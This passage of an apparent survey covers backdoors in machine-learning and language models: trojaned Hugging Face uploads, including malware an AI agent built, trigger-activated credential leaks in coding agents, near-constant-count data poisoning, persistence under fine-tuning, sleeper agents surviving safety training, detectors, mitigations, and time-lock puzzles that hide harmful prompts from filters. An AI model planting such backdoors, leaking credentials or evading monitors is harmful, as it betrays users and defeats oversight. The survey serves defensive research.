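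Other recent uploads were malware disguised as models. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes a fake Llama model, published on 24 November, that contained a program for stealing credentials. An AI agent had built it, and the program's first victim was the agent's own machine. Hugging Face disabled 13 repositories the same day, and the security company JFrog found no sign of other victims. A month earlier, attackers had uploaded many imitations of popular models to mine cryptocurrency. Antipov (2026) reports in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* that one of the most popular fakes contained no neural network.

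In all these cases the attacker put malicious code or text in the files and did not change the behaviour of any weights. The templates aimed at coding agents most resemble a backdoor, because a phrase from the user triggers them. But anyone who opens such a template can read both the trigger and the instruction, so detecting the attack is not computationally hard.

### Backdoors in the weights

Researchers created the recent backdoors in the weights of downloadable language models as demonstrations. In *Backdooring Open-Weight AI Models*, Schneier (2026) pointed to one that the security company ProjectDiscovery published on 6 October 2026. He commented that AI systems are vulnerable to all the supply-chain attacks that affect ordinary software.

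ProjectDiscovery's *How abliterated models can get you pwned* describes a laboratory test on the company's own systems. The researchers modified an open model with about 7 billion weights and ran it through OpenAI's coding tool Codex. The model handled ordinary requests normally but leaked a project's credentials when a chosen phrase appeared. The backdoor worked in all 50 tests with the phrase, and the model responded correctly in all 50 tests without it. With only 50 tests of each kind, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 6%. The whole experiment cost less than $50.

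Mada gave a similar demonstration in *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, putting a backdoor into five open-weight models with different architectures. The models inserted malicious code when working on particular software projects and otherwise behaved normally.

These backdoors are cheap and hard to notice in normal use, but neither demonstration includes a proof that detection is hard. The ProjectDiscovery trigger is a fixed phrase, so a single logged example would reveal it. The original model is also public, so a tester can subtract its weights from those of the edited model. Khilar found triggers this way, but only in much smaller models.

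Comparing weights is harder for an abliterated model, because the difference also includes the edit that the user wanted. One commenter on Schneier's post suggested that users either learn to abliterate models themselves or take their chances with someone else's work. Users who do it themselves, starting from the developer's weights, don't have to trust another editor. General-purpose scanners were still at an early stage in February 2026, when Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* described its findings as groundwork for a practical scanner.

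### A near-constant number of poisoned documents

Developers who train a model in-house avoid edited checkpoints, but they may still train on poisoned web pages. Researchers used to assume that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%, which would make larger models harder to poison because they train on more data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of poisoned documents matters far more than the percentage.

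They trained 72 language models from scratch, each with 600 million to 13 billion weights. Half of the models, including all the largest ones, were trained on about 20 tokens of text per weight, or about 260 billion tokens for the largest. The rest were smaller models trained on half or twice as much text per weight. Each model's training data contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

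For the 13-billion-weight model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. Controlling 0.1% of the tokens would have taken about 155,000 documents of the same length.

The pattern also held in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed how often the backdoor worked.

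This is strong evidence that adding clean data doesn't dilute a simple backdoor, at least up to 13 billion weights. Today's leading models are much larger, and the team didn't test whether the backdoors would survive the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. More complicated behaviour may also take more poisoned examples. ProjectDiscovery says its results agree with the constant-number finding, but it used 125 poisoned examples for its 7-billion-weight model, while 15 had often been enough for a 1.5-billion-weight model. The larger model also had a harder task, so the comparison can't separate the effect of size from that of difficulty.

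Kaneko's theorem still limits the attacker to rules, such as reacting to a phrase, that an efficient algorithm could learn from the same examples. A developer who trains in-house also keeps the data. After seeing the backdoor activate once, the developer can search the data for the trigger and find the documents that introduced the backdoor.

### The persistence theorem

People who download a checkpoint often train it further on their own data, but Goldwasser and colleagues proved that this doesn't always remove a backdoor. Their persistence theorem states that every neural network N has a counterpart N′ that computes exactly the same function but never changes under gradient descent. N′ has one extra layer and is about three times the size of N.

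N′ consists of three copies of N side by side and a final unit that takes a majority vote. Each copy outputs 0 or 1, and the final unit outputs 1 if the total is at least 1.5. Changing a single weight in the copies can affect only one of them. If all three copies output 1, the total can fall only from 3 to 2, and if all three output 0, it can rise only to 1, so the answer stays the same in both cases. The final unit's own weights have a similar margin for error.

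Changing any single weight in N′ does not affect the output, so the gradient is zero and gradient descent leaves every weight unchanged. Any backdoor in N therefore survives in N′, however long the user trains.

But N′ can't learn anything new either, so a user who tried to fine-tune it would see no improvement and would probably discard it. The three copies would also be obvious to anyone who read the weights. The proof also depends on hard yes-or-no outputs, which rarely respond to tiny changes in the weights even without the extra copies. Networks trained by gradient descent use units that respond more gradually.

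The proof also assumes that training affects the weights only through the network's output. It doesn't cover weight decay, a common technique that shrinks all the weights slightly at each step, or adding random noise to many weights at once. It also doesn't cover replacing the last layers, which users often do when adapting a classifier to new categories.

The signature checker is a more realistic threat to someone fine-tuning a model. Ordinary training data contains no valid signatures, so the checker always outputs "invalid" on it. If the checker ends in a ReLU or threshold unit, its weights get zero gradient, so the backdoor survives while the rest of the network can learn normally. Replacing the final layers might remove the part that overrides the classifier's answer, depending on where the attacker put it.

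Neither result describes a backdoor learned from poisoned data, which shares its weights with the rest of the network.

### What fine-tuning does in practice

Gu and colleagues measured how well a learned backdoor survives by adapting a network trained on American traffic signs to Swedish ones. They kept the convolutional layers and retrained the remaining three layers from scratch on clean images. They also tried strengthened versions of the backdoor. The table shows average accuracy in percent:

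| Original American network | Swedish signs without the trigger | Swedish signs with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 72.7 | 70.2 |
| Backdoored | 74.9 | 61.6 |
| Backdoored, strengthened | 68.3 | 45.1 |
| Backdoored, strengthened most | 59.4 | 30.8 |

On American signs, the trigger had reduced accuracy to 1.3%. After retraining, it lowered the basic backdoored network's accuracy by only about 13 percentage points, so most of the effect was gone. The strengthened versions kept more of the effect but were less accurate on ordinary images, which a user might notice. The test was also fairly favourable to the attacker, because retraining left the convolutional layers unchanged.

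Souly and colleagues tested a backdoor that made a 6.9-billion-parameter language model switch from English to German. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. The rate depended on how they had mixed the poisoned examples with the clean ones, but they had too few cases to find a general rule. The sleeper agents described earlier kept their backdoors through safety training. Fine-tuning can therefore weaken a learned backdoor, but users can't rely on it to remove one.

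### Verifying the randomness and the training

An attacker can plant some backdoors by controlling only the random numbers used in training, and preventing that takes few resources. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the client could supply the random numbers, the trainer could prove that they were sampled correctly, or several servers could generate them jointly, provided at least one server is honest. Public services such as drand already do something similar. A group of organisations has run drand since 2019, and it publishes a new random number at least every 30 seconds.

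A trainer could publish a hash of the code and data, then use the next number from a public randomness source as the seed for all the randomness in training. Because the code and data are fixed first, the trainer can't adjust them to suit the seed. For a random-feature network, anyone could then regenerate the hidden layer from the seed and check that it matches, which would rule out the backdoors planted in that layer. In most networks, however, training overwrites the starting weights, so the client also needs evidence that training began from them.

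The most direct check is to repeat the training and compare the results. This takes as much computation as the original run, so it's no use to a client who outsourced the work for lack of computing power, although an independent auditor could do it. The auditor would need the full training data, which the developers of most open-weight models don't publish.

Another obstacle is that different graphics processors can add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently, and these tiny discrepancies grow during training. The auditor could accept small differences in the final weights, but a faint planted change might then pass as rounding error. In 2024 Srivastava, Arora and Boneh repeated training exactly across three kinds of processor by using extra precision and recording some rounding decisions. They demonstrated the method on ResNet-50 and a language model with 117 million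 weights, which is tiny by current standards.

With a cryptographic proof of training, the client could check the trainer's work without repeating it. The trainer would produce a short proof that the weights resulted from the agreed code, data and random numbers. Such proofs are quick to check but slow to produce. In 2024 Abbaszadeh and colleagues reported a system that took about 15 minutes per training step for a network with 10 million weights, while the client could check the proof in 130 milliseconds. At that speed, proving a run of 10,000 steps would take more than three months.

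All these methods also require an agreed procedure to check against. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that verification is much harder when the client is buying expertise as well as computing power, because the seller then chooses the procedure. None of the methods shows that the data are safe. A proof that a model was trained on 260 billion tokens of web text would still be valid if 250 of the documents were poisoned.

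### Signing models

Signing a model digitally takes far less computation than producing a proof of training. The signature shows who published a file and that nobody has altered it since. The Open Source Security Foundation released version 1.0 of a tool for signing models in April 2025. Signatures would help if someone broke into a hub and replaced a file, provided that users checked the signatures and the signing keys were stored elsewhere. *Hugging Face CEO* (Stan, 2026) discusses a break-in at Hugging Face.

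But a signature doesn't show that the signer is honest, and the people behind the malicious GGUF files could have signed them too. An edited model would need a signed record of every step from the original weights to the final file, and the user would still have to trust each person who made a change. In November 2026 a new account could still publish a fake Llama model on Hugging Face, so a listing there is not evidence of where a model came from.

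### Whether anyone has found a cryptographic backdoor in use

There appears to be no public report of a cryptographically hidden backdoor in a model that people were using. This is weak evidence that none exists, because such backdoors are designed to escape detection. However, the constructions that are provably undetectable from the weights apply to networks that people rarely distribute, such as those with random, untrained hidden layers. The signature checker works with any classifier, but someone who examined the weights closely could find it.

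Attackers also have little reason to use such advanced methods now. The November uploads got thousands of downloads with a trojan and a few lines of readable text. If hubs start to catch these simpler attacks reliably, attackers will have more reason to hide backdoors in the weights.

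## Which defences the theorems rule out and which remain

Signatures and proofs of training help users who can trace how someone made a model. Other users have only the model itself to examine, and for them the undetectability theorems seem to cap what any defence can achieve. The argument runs as follows:

1. A defence should work on any model that someone hands over.
2. There are backdoored models that no efficient test can tell from clean ones.
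3. Every efficient detector therefore either misses some backdoored models or rejects the clean models that resemble them.
4. For the same reason, no efficient test can certify that a model of unknown origin is robust to adversarial examples.

Organisations often get models from other companies or public repositories and never see the training data, so they have a practical reason to want a defence that works on any model. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a US intelligence research programme that began in 2020 and looked for backdoors in finished models for this reason.

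Whether a backdoor can be undetectable depends on the detector's access to the model. The signature-checker backdoor can be added to any classifier, so if one-way functions exist, black-box access is never enough to detect it. For detectors with access to the weights, the proofs cover only random-feature networks and a few other unusual designs. They still rule out a test that works on every model, since such a test would have to work on those designs too.

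But a defender can settle for a defence that covers only some networks. A bank might accept only standard convolutional networks with every layer trained, and reject anything with frozen random layers, obfuscated code or added noise. This policy would turn away some honest suppliers, but no theorem shows that backdoors in the remaining networks are undetectable from their weights. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone using an untrusted party's classifier must assume the risk of a planted backdoor. This is sensible advice for ordinary deep networks too, but only because nobody has a reliable test for backdoors in them yet.

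The cap therefore applies to efficient static detectors that have to work on every model. Other defences fare differently:

| Defence | What the theorems imply |
|---|---|
| Efficiently testing any model's outputs | Impossible if one-way functions exist |
| Efficiently testing any model's weights | Impossible if the lattice problems are hard |
| Efficiently testing the weights of ordinary trained networks | Open |
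| Efficiently deciding whether a given input is a trigger | Possible for efficiently learnable classes if the backdoor changes few enough answers; impossible for all circuits if one-way functions and obfuscation exist |
| Cleaning a model without testing it for backdoors | Possible when the correct answers follow certain simple rules |
| Checking how someone made the model | Not ruled out |

### The comparison with computer viruses

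In the 1980s Fred Cohen proved that no detector can correctly decide, for every program, whether it is a virus. If someone had such a detector, they could write a program that runs the detector on its own code, spreads if the verdict is "harmless", and does nothing if the verdict is "virus", so either verdict would be wrong.

Antivirus software is useful anyway, because it only has to catch the viruses that people actually write. Vendors collect samples from infected computers, find telltale fragments of code, and send updates to their customers. Their software also monitors running programs for suspicious behaviour. New malware can still get through until someone submits a sample.

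Backdoor detectors could be useful without being universal, as ordinary malware scanners are. Those scanners already help with model files, and Microsoft runs one on prominent models in its catalogue. But they look for malicious code, and a backdoor in the weights doesn't contain any.

Undetectable backdoors are also worse than Cohen's program in that they defeat every efficient detector, whereas his program defeats the particular detector it contains and might be caught by another. Running several efficient detectors together doesn't help, because the combination is itself an efficient detector. However, Cohen's proof applies even to detectors with unlimited time, and such detectors could find most of the planted backdoors.

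Backdoor samples are harder to get than virus samples. Kaneko notes that they come from red teaming, in which testers try to provoke misbehaviour, or from investigations after an attack. Some samples may be mislabelled, but more data can make up for this. If a quarter of the labels are wrong, a learner needs about four times as many samples.

### How detectors do on learned backdoors

The TrojAI programme tested competing teams' detectors on models the teams couldn't see in advance. Reese and colleagues describe two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in the weights without running the model. It was fast and did best on small models when the teams had clean models for comparison, but in large models the backdoor's effect on the weights was too faint to stand out. Trigger inversion searches for an input that activates the backdoor. It took much more computing time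 but was arguably the most successful approach, especially on larger models.

Detectors that worked for images often failed for text, and adapting them took the teams a lot of work. The programme also found, as Khaddaj and colleagues did, that ordinary models can contain features an attacker could use as triggers, such as a learned association between cows and grass.

For large language models, the TrojAI report describes traditional detection methods as obsolete and computationally infeasible, because there are too many possible text inputs and a trigger could be an abstract concept or the context of a conversation. This seems too pessimistic for simple triggers. At about the same time, *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) presented a Microsoft scanner that exploits two properties of poisoned language models. The models tend to memorise the poisoned examples,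 and their outputs and internal attention patterns change in distinctive ways when the trigger is present. The scanner gets the model to leak memorised text, looks for recurring strings, and ranks them by how strongly they produce those changes.

According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. A harder test used six models with backdoors that made them write insecure code, and the scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most of them. AI News' *Microsoft unveils method detect sleeper agent backdoors* reports that the scanner outperformed two earlier ones, one of which works only if the user already knows what the misbehaviour looks like.

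This is a strong result for fixed triggers, but 13 clean models are too few to establish a low false alarm rate, and the true rate could be as high as about 20%. Even a 1% rate would mean about 30,000 false alarms on a hub with three million clean models.

The scanner may also miss triggers that depend on meaning. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the sampling idea on a model whose trigger was an obsessive way of writing about Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 short texts that the model generated without a prompt was related to the backdoor. That text, a question about the title of the fourth book, wouldn't have activated it. The experiment tested simple sampling, not Microsoft's full scanner, but it shows how rarely such a trigger may appear in a model's output.

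Activation probes check each input as it arrives, so they avoid the search for a trigger. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a probe that MacDiarmid and colleagues built in 2024 to detect sleeper agents, such as a model that behaves normally when the year is 2023 and misbehaves when it is 2024. They recorded the model's activations on two contrasting sets of prompts, neither of which contained the trigger or the harmful behaviour. The difference between the two sets' average activations gave a direction, and the probe scores a new input by how far its activations lie in that direction.

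The probe's AUROC was above 99%, meaning that a randomly chosen triggered input scored higher than a randomly chosen clean one more than 99% of the time. But the researchers had trained these models to misbehave, and the probe might not work as well on a backdoor trained to evade it.

*LLM Forensics* (2026) looked for more specific internal signals in models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters whose triggers made them switch from English to French or German. Some features separated triggered prompts from other prompts almost perfectly, but the researchers found them using prompts that contained the triggers, which a defender may not know. Features that detected the trigger also didn't necessarily control the language switch, so finding one doesn't always show how to disable the backdoor.

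Reese and colleagues consider complete removal an unsolved problem, because defenders can't be certain that nothing remains. Antipov (2026), in *Ваш ИИ может быть заминирован*, describes three newer methods:

- One finds the directions in a fine-tuned model's added weights through which the backdoor acts, and removes them without retraining. It reduced the attack's success rate from almost 100% to below 10%.
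- Another adds several blocks to the model during training and steers the malicious behaviour into one of them, which the developer then switches off. In most tests on four families of models, success fell from 100% to between 0% and 10%.
- The third doesn't require knowledge of the trigger or a clean copy of the model. The defender plants different backdoors in several copies, finds the components that they all affect, suppresses those components, and briefly retrains the model.

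These are large improvements, but a remaining success rate of 10% could be enough for a persistent attacker. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance, 22 attempts would give about a 90% chance of at least one success.

### Why these results don't extend to planted constructions

All these methods rely on traces that learning leaves in a model, and the planted constructions don't have to contain such traces. Microsoft's scanner works only if the model has memorised its triggers, but a signature checker doesn't have to be trained on triggers. To extract a valid signature from the model, the scanner or trigger inversion would have to forge one. For the cosine network, an efficient weight analysis that recognised the backdoor would solve continuous LWE.

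A probe is more likely to work against the signature checker, because the network's activations must change when the input contains a valid signature. But Christiano and colleagues' obfuscated circuits show that runtime detection can also fail, even when the defender has the full program and the trigger.

Kaneko proved that poisoning can install only rules that an efficient algorithm could learn from the same kind of data, so a defence's good results on models fine-tuned with poisoned data are poor evidence that it works against planted constructions. The most relevant tests are by Choudhary and colleagues, who found that three existing detectors did little better than guessing on sparse planted backdoors.

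### Averaging over noisy inputs

A defender can also try to make a backdoor harmless without finding out whether the model has one. Goldwasser and colleagues analysed one such method in their 2022 paper. The defender makes many copies of an input x, adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate of each copy, runs the model h on the noisy copies, and uses the average of the outputs, h̃(x), in place of h(x).

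Their theorem assumes that answers lie between −1 and 1, that inputs are uniformly distributed over some region, and that the true function changes slowly. Moving an input by a distance r must change the true answer by at most Lr. With d coordinates, the averaged model then satisfies two bounds:

|h̃(x) − h̃(y)| ≤ (e√2/σ) · ‖x − y‖

error(h̃) ≤ error(h) + 2Lσ√d

Because of the bound on |h̃(x) − h̃(y)|, small changes to an input can't change the answer much. This bound holds for every model, even a maliciously designed one, because two nearby inputs have almost the same distribution of noisy copies. The bound on the error requires the smoothness assumption, but a defender who doubts that assumption can measure the averaged model's accuracy directly.

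In Goldwasser and colleagues' example, the original error is ε, L is at most d^(−3/4), and σ is εd^(1/4). The averaged model's error is then at most 3ε, and moving an input by up to εd^(1/4)/(4√2e) changes its answer by at most ¼. They note that if the inputs are binary, an attacker must flip on the order of √d bits to have a large effect.

The constants make this guarantee weak at realistic sizes. With a million inputs and ε = 0.05, the safe distance is about 0.1, while flipping one input from 0 to 1 moves the whole input by 1. The stated bound covers a single flip only when there are at least about nine billion inputs. A more exact calculation of how much the noisy copies overlap reduces this to about 17 million. By the paper's estimate, averaging also takes 1,000 runs of the model to get within 0.1 of the true average with about 99% confidence, and 100,000 runs to get within 0.01.

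Noise can disable the plain signature checker, because changing one bit of a signature makes it invalid. But an attacker who expects this can protect the signature with an error-correcting code or use a larger trigger. More noise might overcome these measures but could also make the model useless on clean inputs. In the cosine network, for instance, moving the input by a distance of 1 already scrambles the hidden units' outputs, so noise large enough to mask the trigger would also destroy the network's normal output.

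Averaging is also weak against an attacker who wants a wrong answer on one particular input. The attacker can corrupt the model's answers on everything near that input without noticeably affecting overall accuracy, and the average will then be stable but wrong.

### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) avoid this problem by querying the model far from the suspicious input. They compare this to washing your hands, which removes any germs without your needing to know whether they are there.

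The technique, called random self-reduction, replaces a question about one chosen input with questions about random inputs. Suppose the correct answer for each input x is 7x modulo 100, and an attacker has corrupted the model's answer for x = 27. A defender who knows that the rule is multiplication by some fixed number, but doesn't know the number, can recover the right answer. The defender picks a random number, say 40, and runs the model on 40 and on 27 − 40, which is 87 modulo 100. The answers are 80 and 9, and their sum, 89, is the correct answer for 27.

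The attacker chose 27 but couldn't predict 40. Each of the two queries is equally likely to be any input, so the chance that either one hits the corrupted input is at most 2%. The defender can repeat the process with new random numbers and take the most common result.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues define two kinds of defence. A global mitigator produces a complete clean model, while a local mitigator takes one input and produces the answer that a clean model would give. In both cases, the result must be essentially the same for any sufficiently accurate model the attacker supplies. Mitigation must also use fewer resources than training a new model, since otherwise the defender could discard the suspect model and train a replacement. Both kinds need only black-box access to the suspect model.

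The suspect model must be accurate on average, which the defender can test. The correct answers must also follow a suitable kind of rule, which the defender usually has to assume. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues let the attacker choose the input but not the data distribution. In Christiano and colleagues' game, the attacker chooses the distribution and the trigger is picked at random.

The global mitigator applies when every input is a list of +1s and −1s, all lists are equally likely, and the labels are close to a "Fourier-heavy" function. Any function of such a list is a weighted sum of parities, which are products of some of the list's entries. For example, the majority vote of entries a, b and c is ½a + ½b + ½c − ½abc. A function is τ-heavy if all its non-zero weights are at least τ in absolute value, so the majority vote is ½-heavy.

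The mitigator uses the Goldreich–Levin algorithm to find the parities with large weights in the suspect model without trying every parity. If the model is accurate enough, an attacker can't have shifted any weight by more than τ/3. In the majority example, the four true weights still have magnitude at least 0.33, and all the others stay below 0.17. A cut-off of 0.25 therefore finds the same four parities whatever the attacker did. The mitigator then estimates their weights again from fresh labelled data, so the attacker has no influence on the result.

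The mitigator can be much faster than learning from scratch. For decision trees whose depth is the logarithm of the number of inputs n, a standard learning method takes about n^(log n) steps, while the mitigator takes polynomial time. However, the theorem requires the suspect model to be extremely accurate. With 1,024 inputs and a depth of 10, its error rate must be at most (τ/12)², or about one in 38 million.

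A local mitigator can handle rules that are close to linear functions of n real numbers. The subtraction trick might produce an invalid input for these rules, so the mitigator picks two random points that lie on a line with the suspicious input. Each point on its own is uniformly distributed over the valid inputs, so the model is probably accurate at both. The mitigator extends the line through the model's two answers to predict the answer at the suspicious input, then repeats this and takes the median. It needs no labelled data, and the number of queries doesn't depend on n.

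Extending the line magnifies small errors by a factor of about n, the number of input variables, because in high dimensions the two random points tend to be close together and far from the suspicious input. To guarantee an answer within 0.1 with 1,000 variables, the suspect model must be within 0.000005 of the correct answer on most inputs. An improved version reduces the factor to about n^0.9 if the noise in the true labels isn't malicious. Another version handles polynomials of degree d, but its error can grow by a factor of order (nd²)^d, which is about 700 billion for a cubic with 1,000 variables.

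No cleaning method can work for every task. If the labels are completely random, the model's answer on one input gives no information about any other input, so cleaning the model takes about as much data as learning from scratch.

The conditions concern the correct answers and the distribution of inputs, not the network's architecture, so whether they hold depends on the task. Image recognition doesn't appear to meet them, because photographs aren't uniformly distributed over a simple region and nobody knows how to work out whether one photograph shows a cat from a model's answers on random other photographs. Language tasks have the same problem. A credit score based on a linear formula might qualify, but a bank with a few thousand labelled examples could fit a new formula itself. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues describe their results as preliminary and leave open whether the results extend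 to broader families of real-world data.

### Filters that screen prompts

Some impossibility results concern adversarial inputs instead of tampered models, so they could also apply to honestly trained models. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, study filters that screen prompts before they reach a language model. They prove that, for some language models, there are harmful prompts that a filter cannot distinguish from innocent ones if it runs much faster than the model.

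The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but slow to solve. In one design, the solver starts with 2 and squares it repeatedly modulo the product of two secret primes. With a product of 77 and ten squarings, the sequence runs 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and so on, ending at 16. The puzzle's maker can take a shortcut because they know that 77 is 7 × 11. Ten squarings raise 2 to the power 1,024. Dividing 1,024 by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1), or 60, leaves a remainder of 4, so the answer is 2⁴, or 16. When the numbers are large, nobody knows a way to skip the squarings without the primes.

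In Ball and colleagues' construction, the random choices in an ordinary-looking prompt encode a puzzle that conceals a harmful instruction. The model has enough time to solve the puzzle and follow the instruction, but the filter doesn't have enough time to detect the instruction.

Ball and colleagues acknowledge that their model's behaviour may be contrived. There is no obvious reason why an honestly trained model would decode a hidden puzzle from an innocent-looking prompt, and the filter would catch a prompt that explained how to do so. The theorem therefore rules out a fast filter that works for every language model, but it doesn't show that any particular honestly trained model is impossible to protect. Two other versions of the theorem rule out every polynomial-time filter, but they require a model built to work with a secret or public key.

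Ball and colleagues conclude that external filters can't make a language model safe and that defences need access to its internals. This is too strong in practice, because a filter can still block many ordinary harmful prompts. The theorem doesn't cover activation probes, which read the model's internal state while it processes the prompt and so can use the work the model has already done to solve the puzzle.
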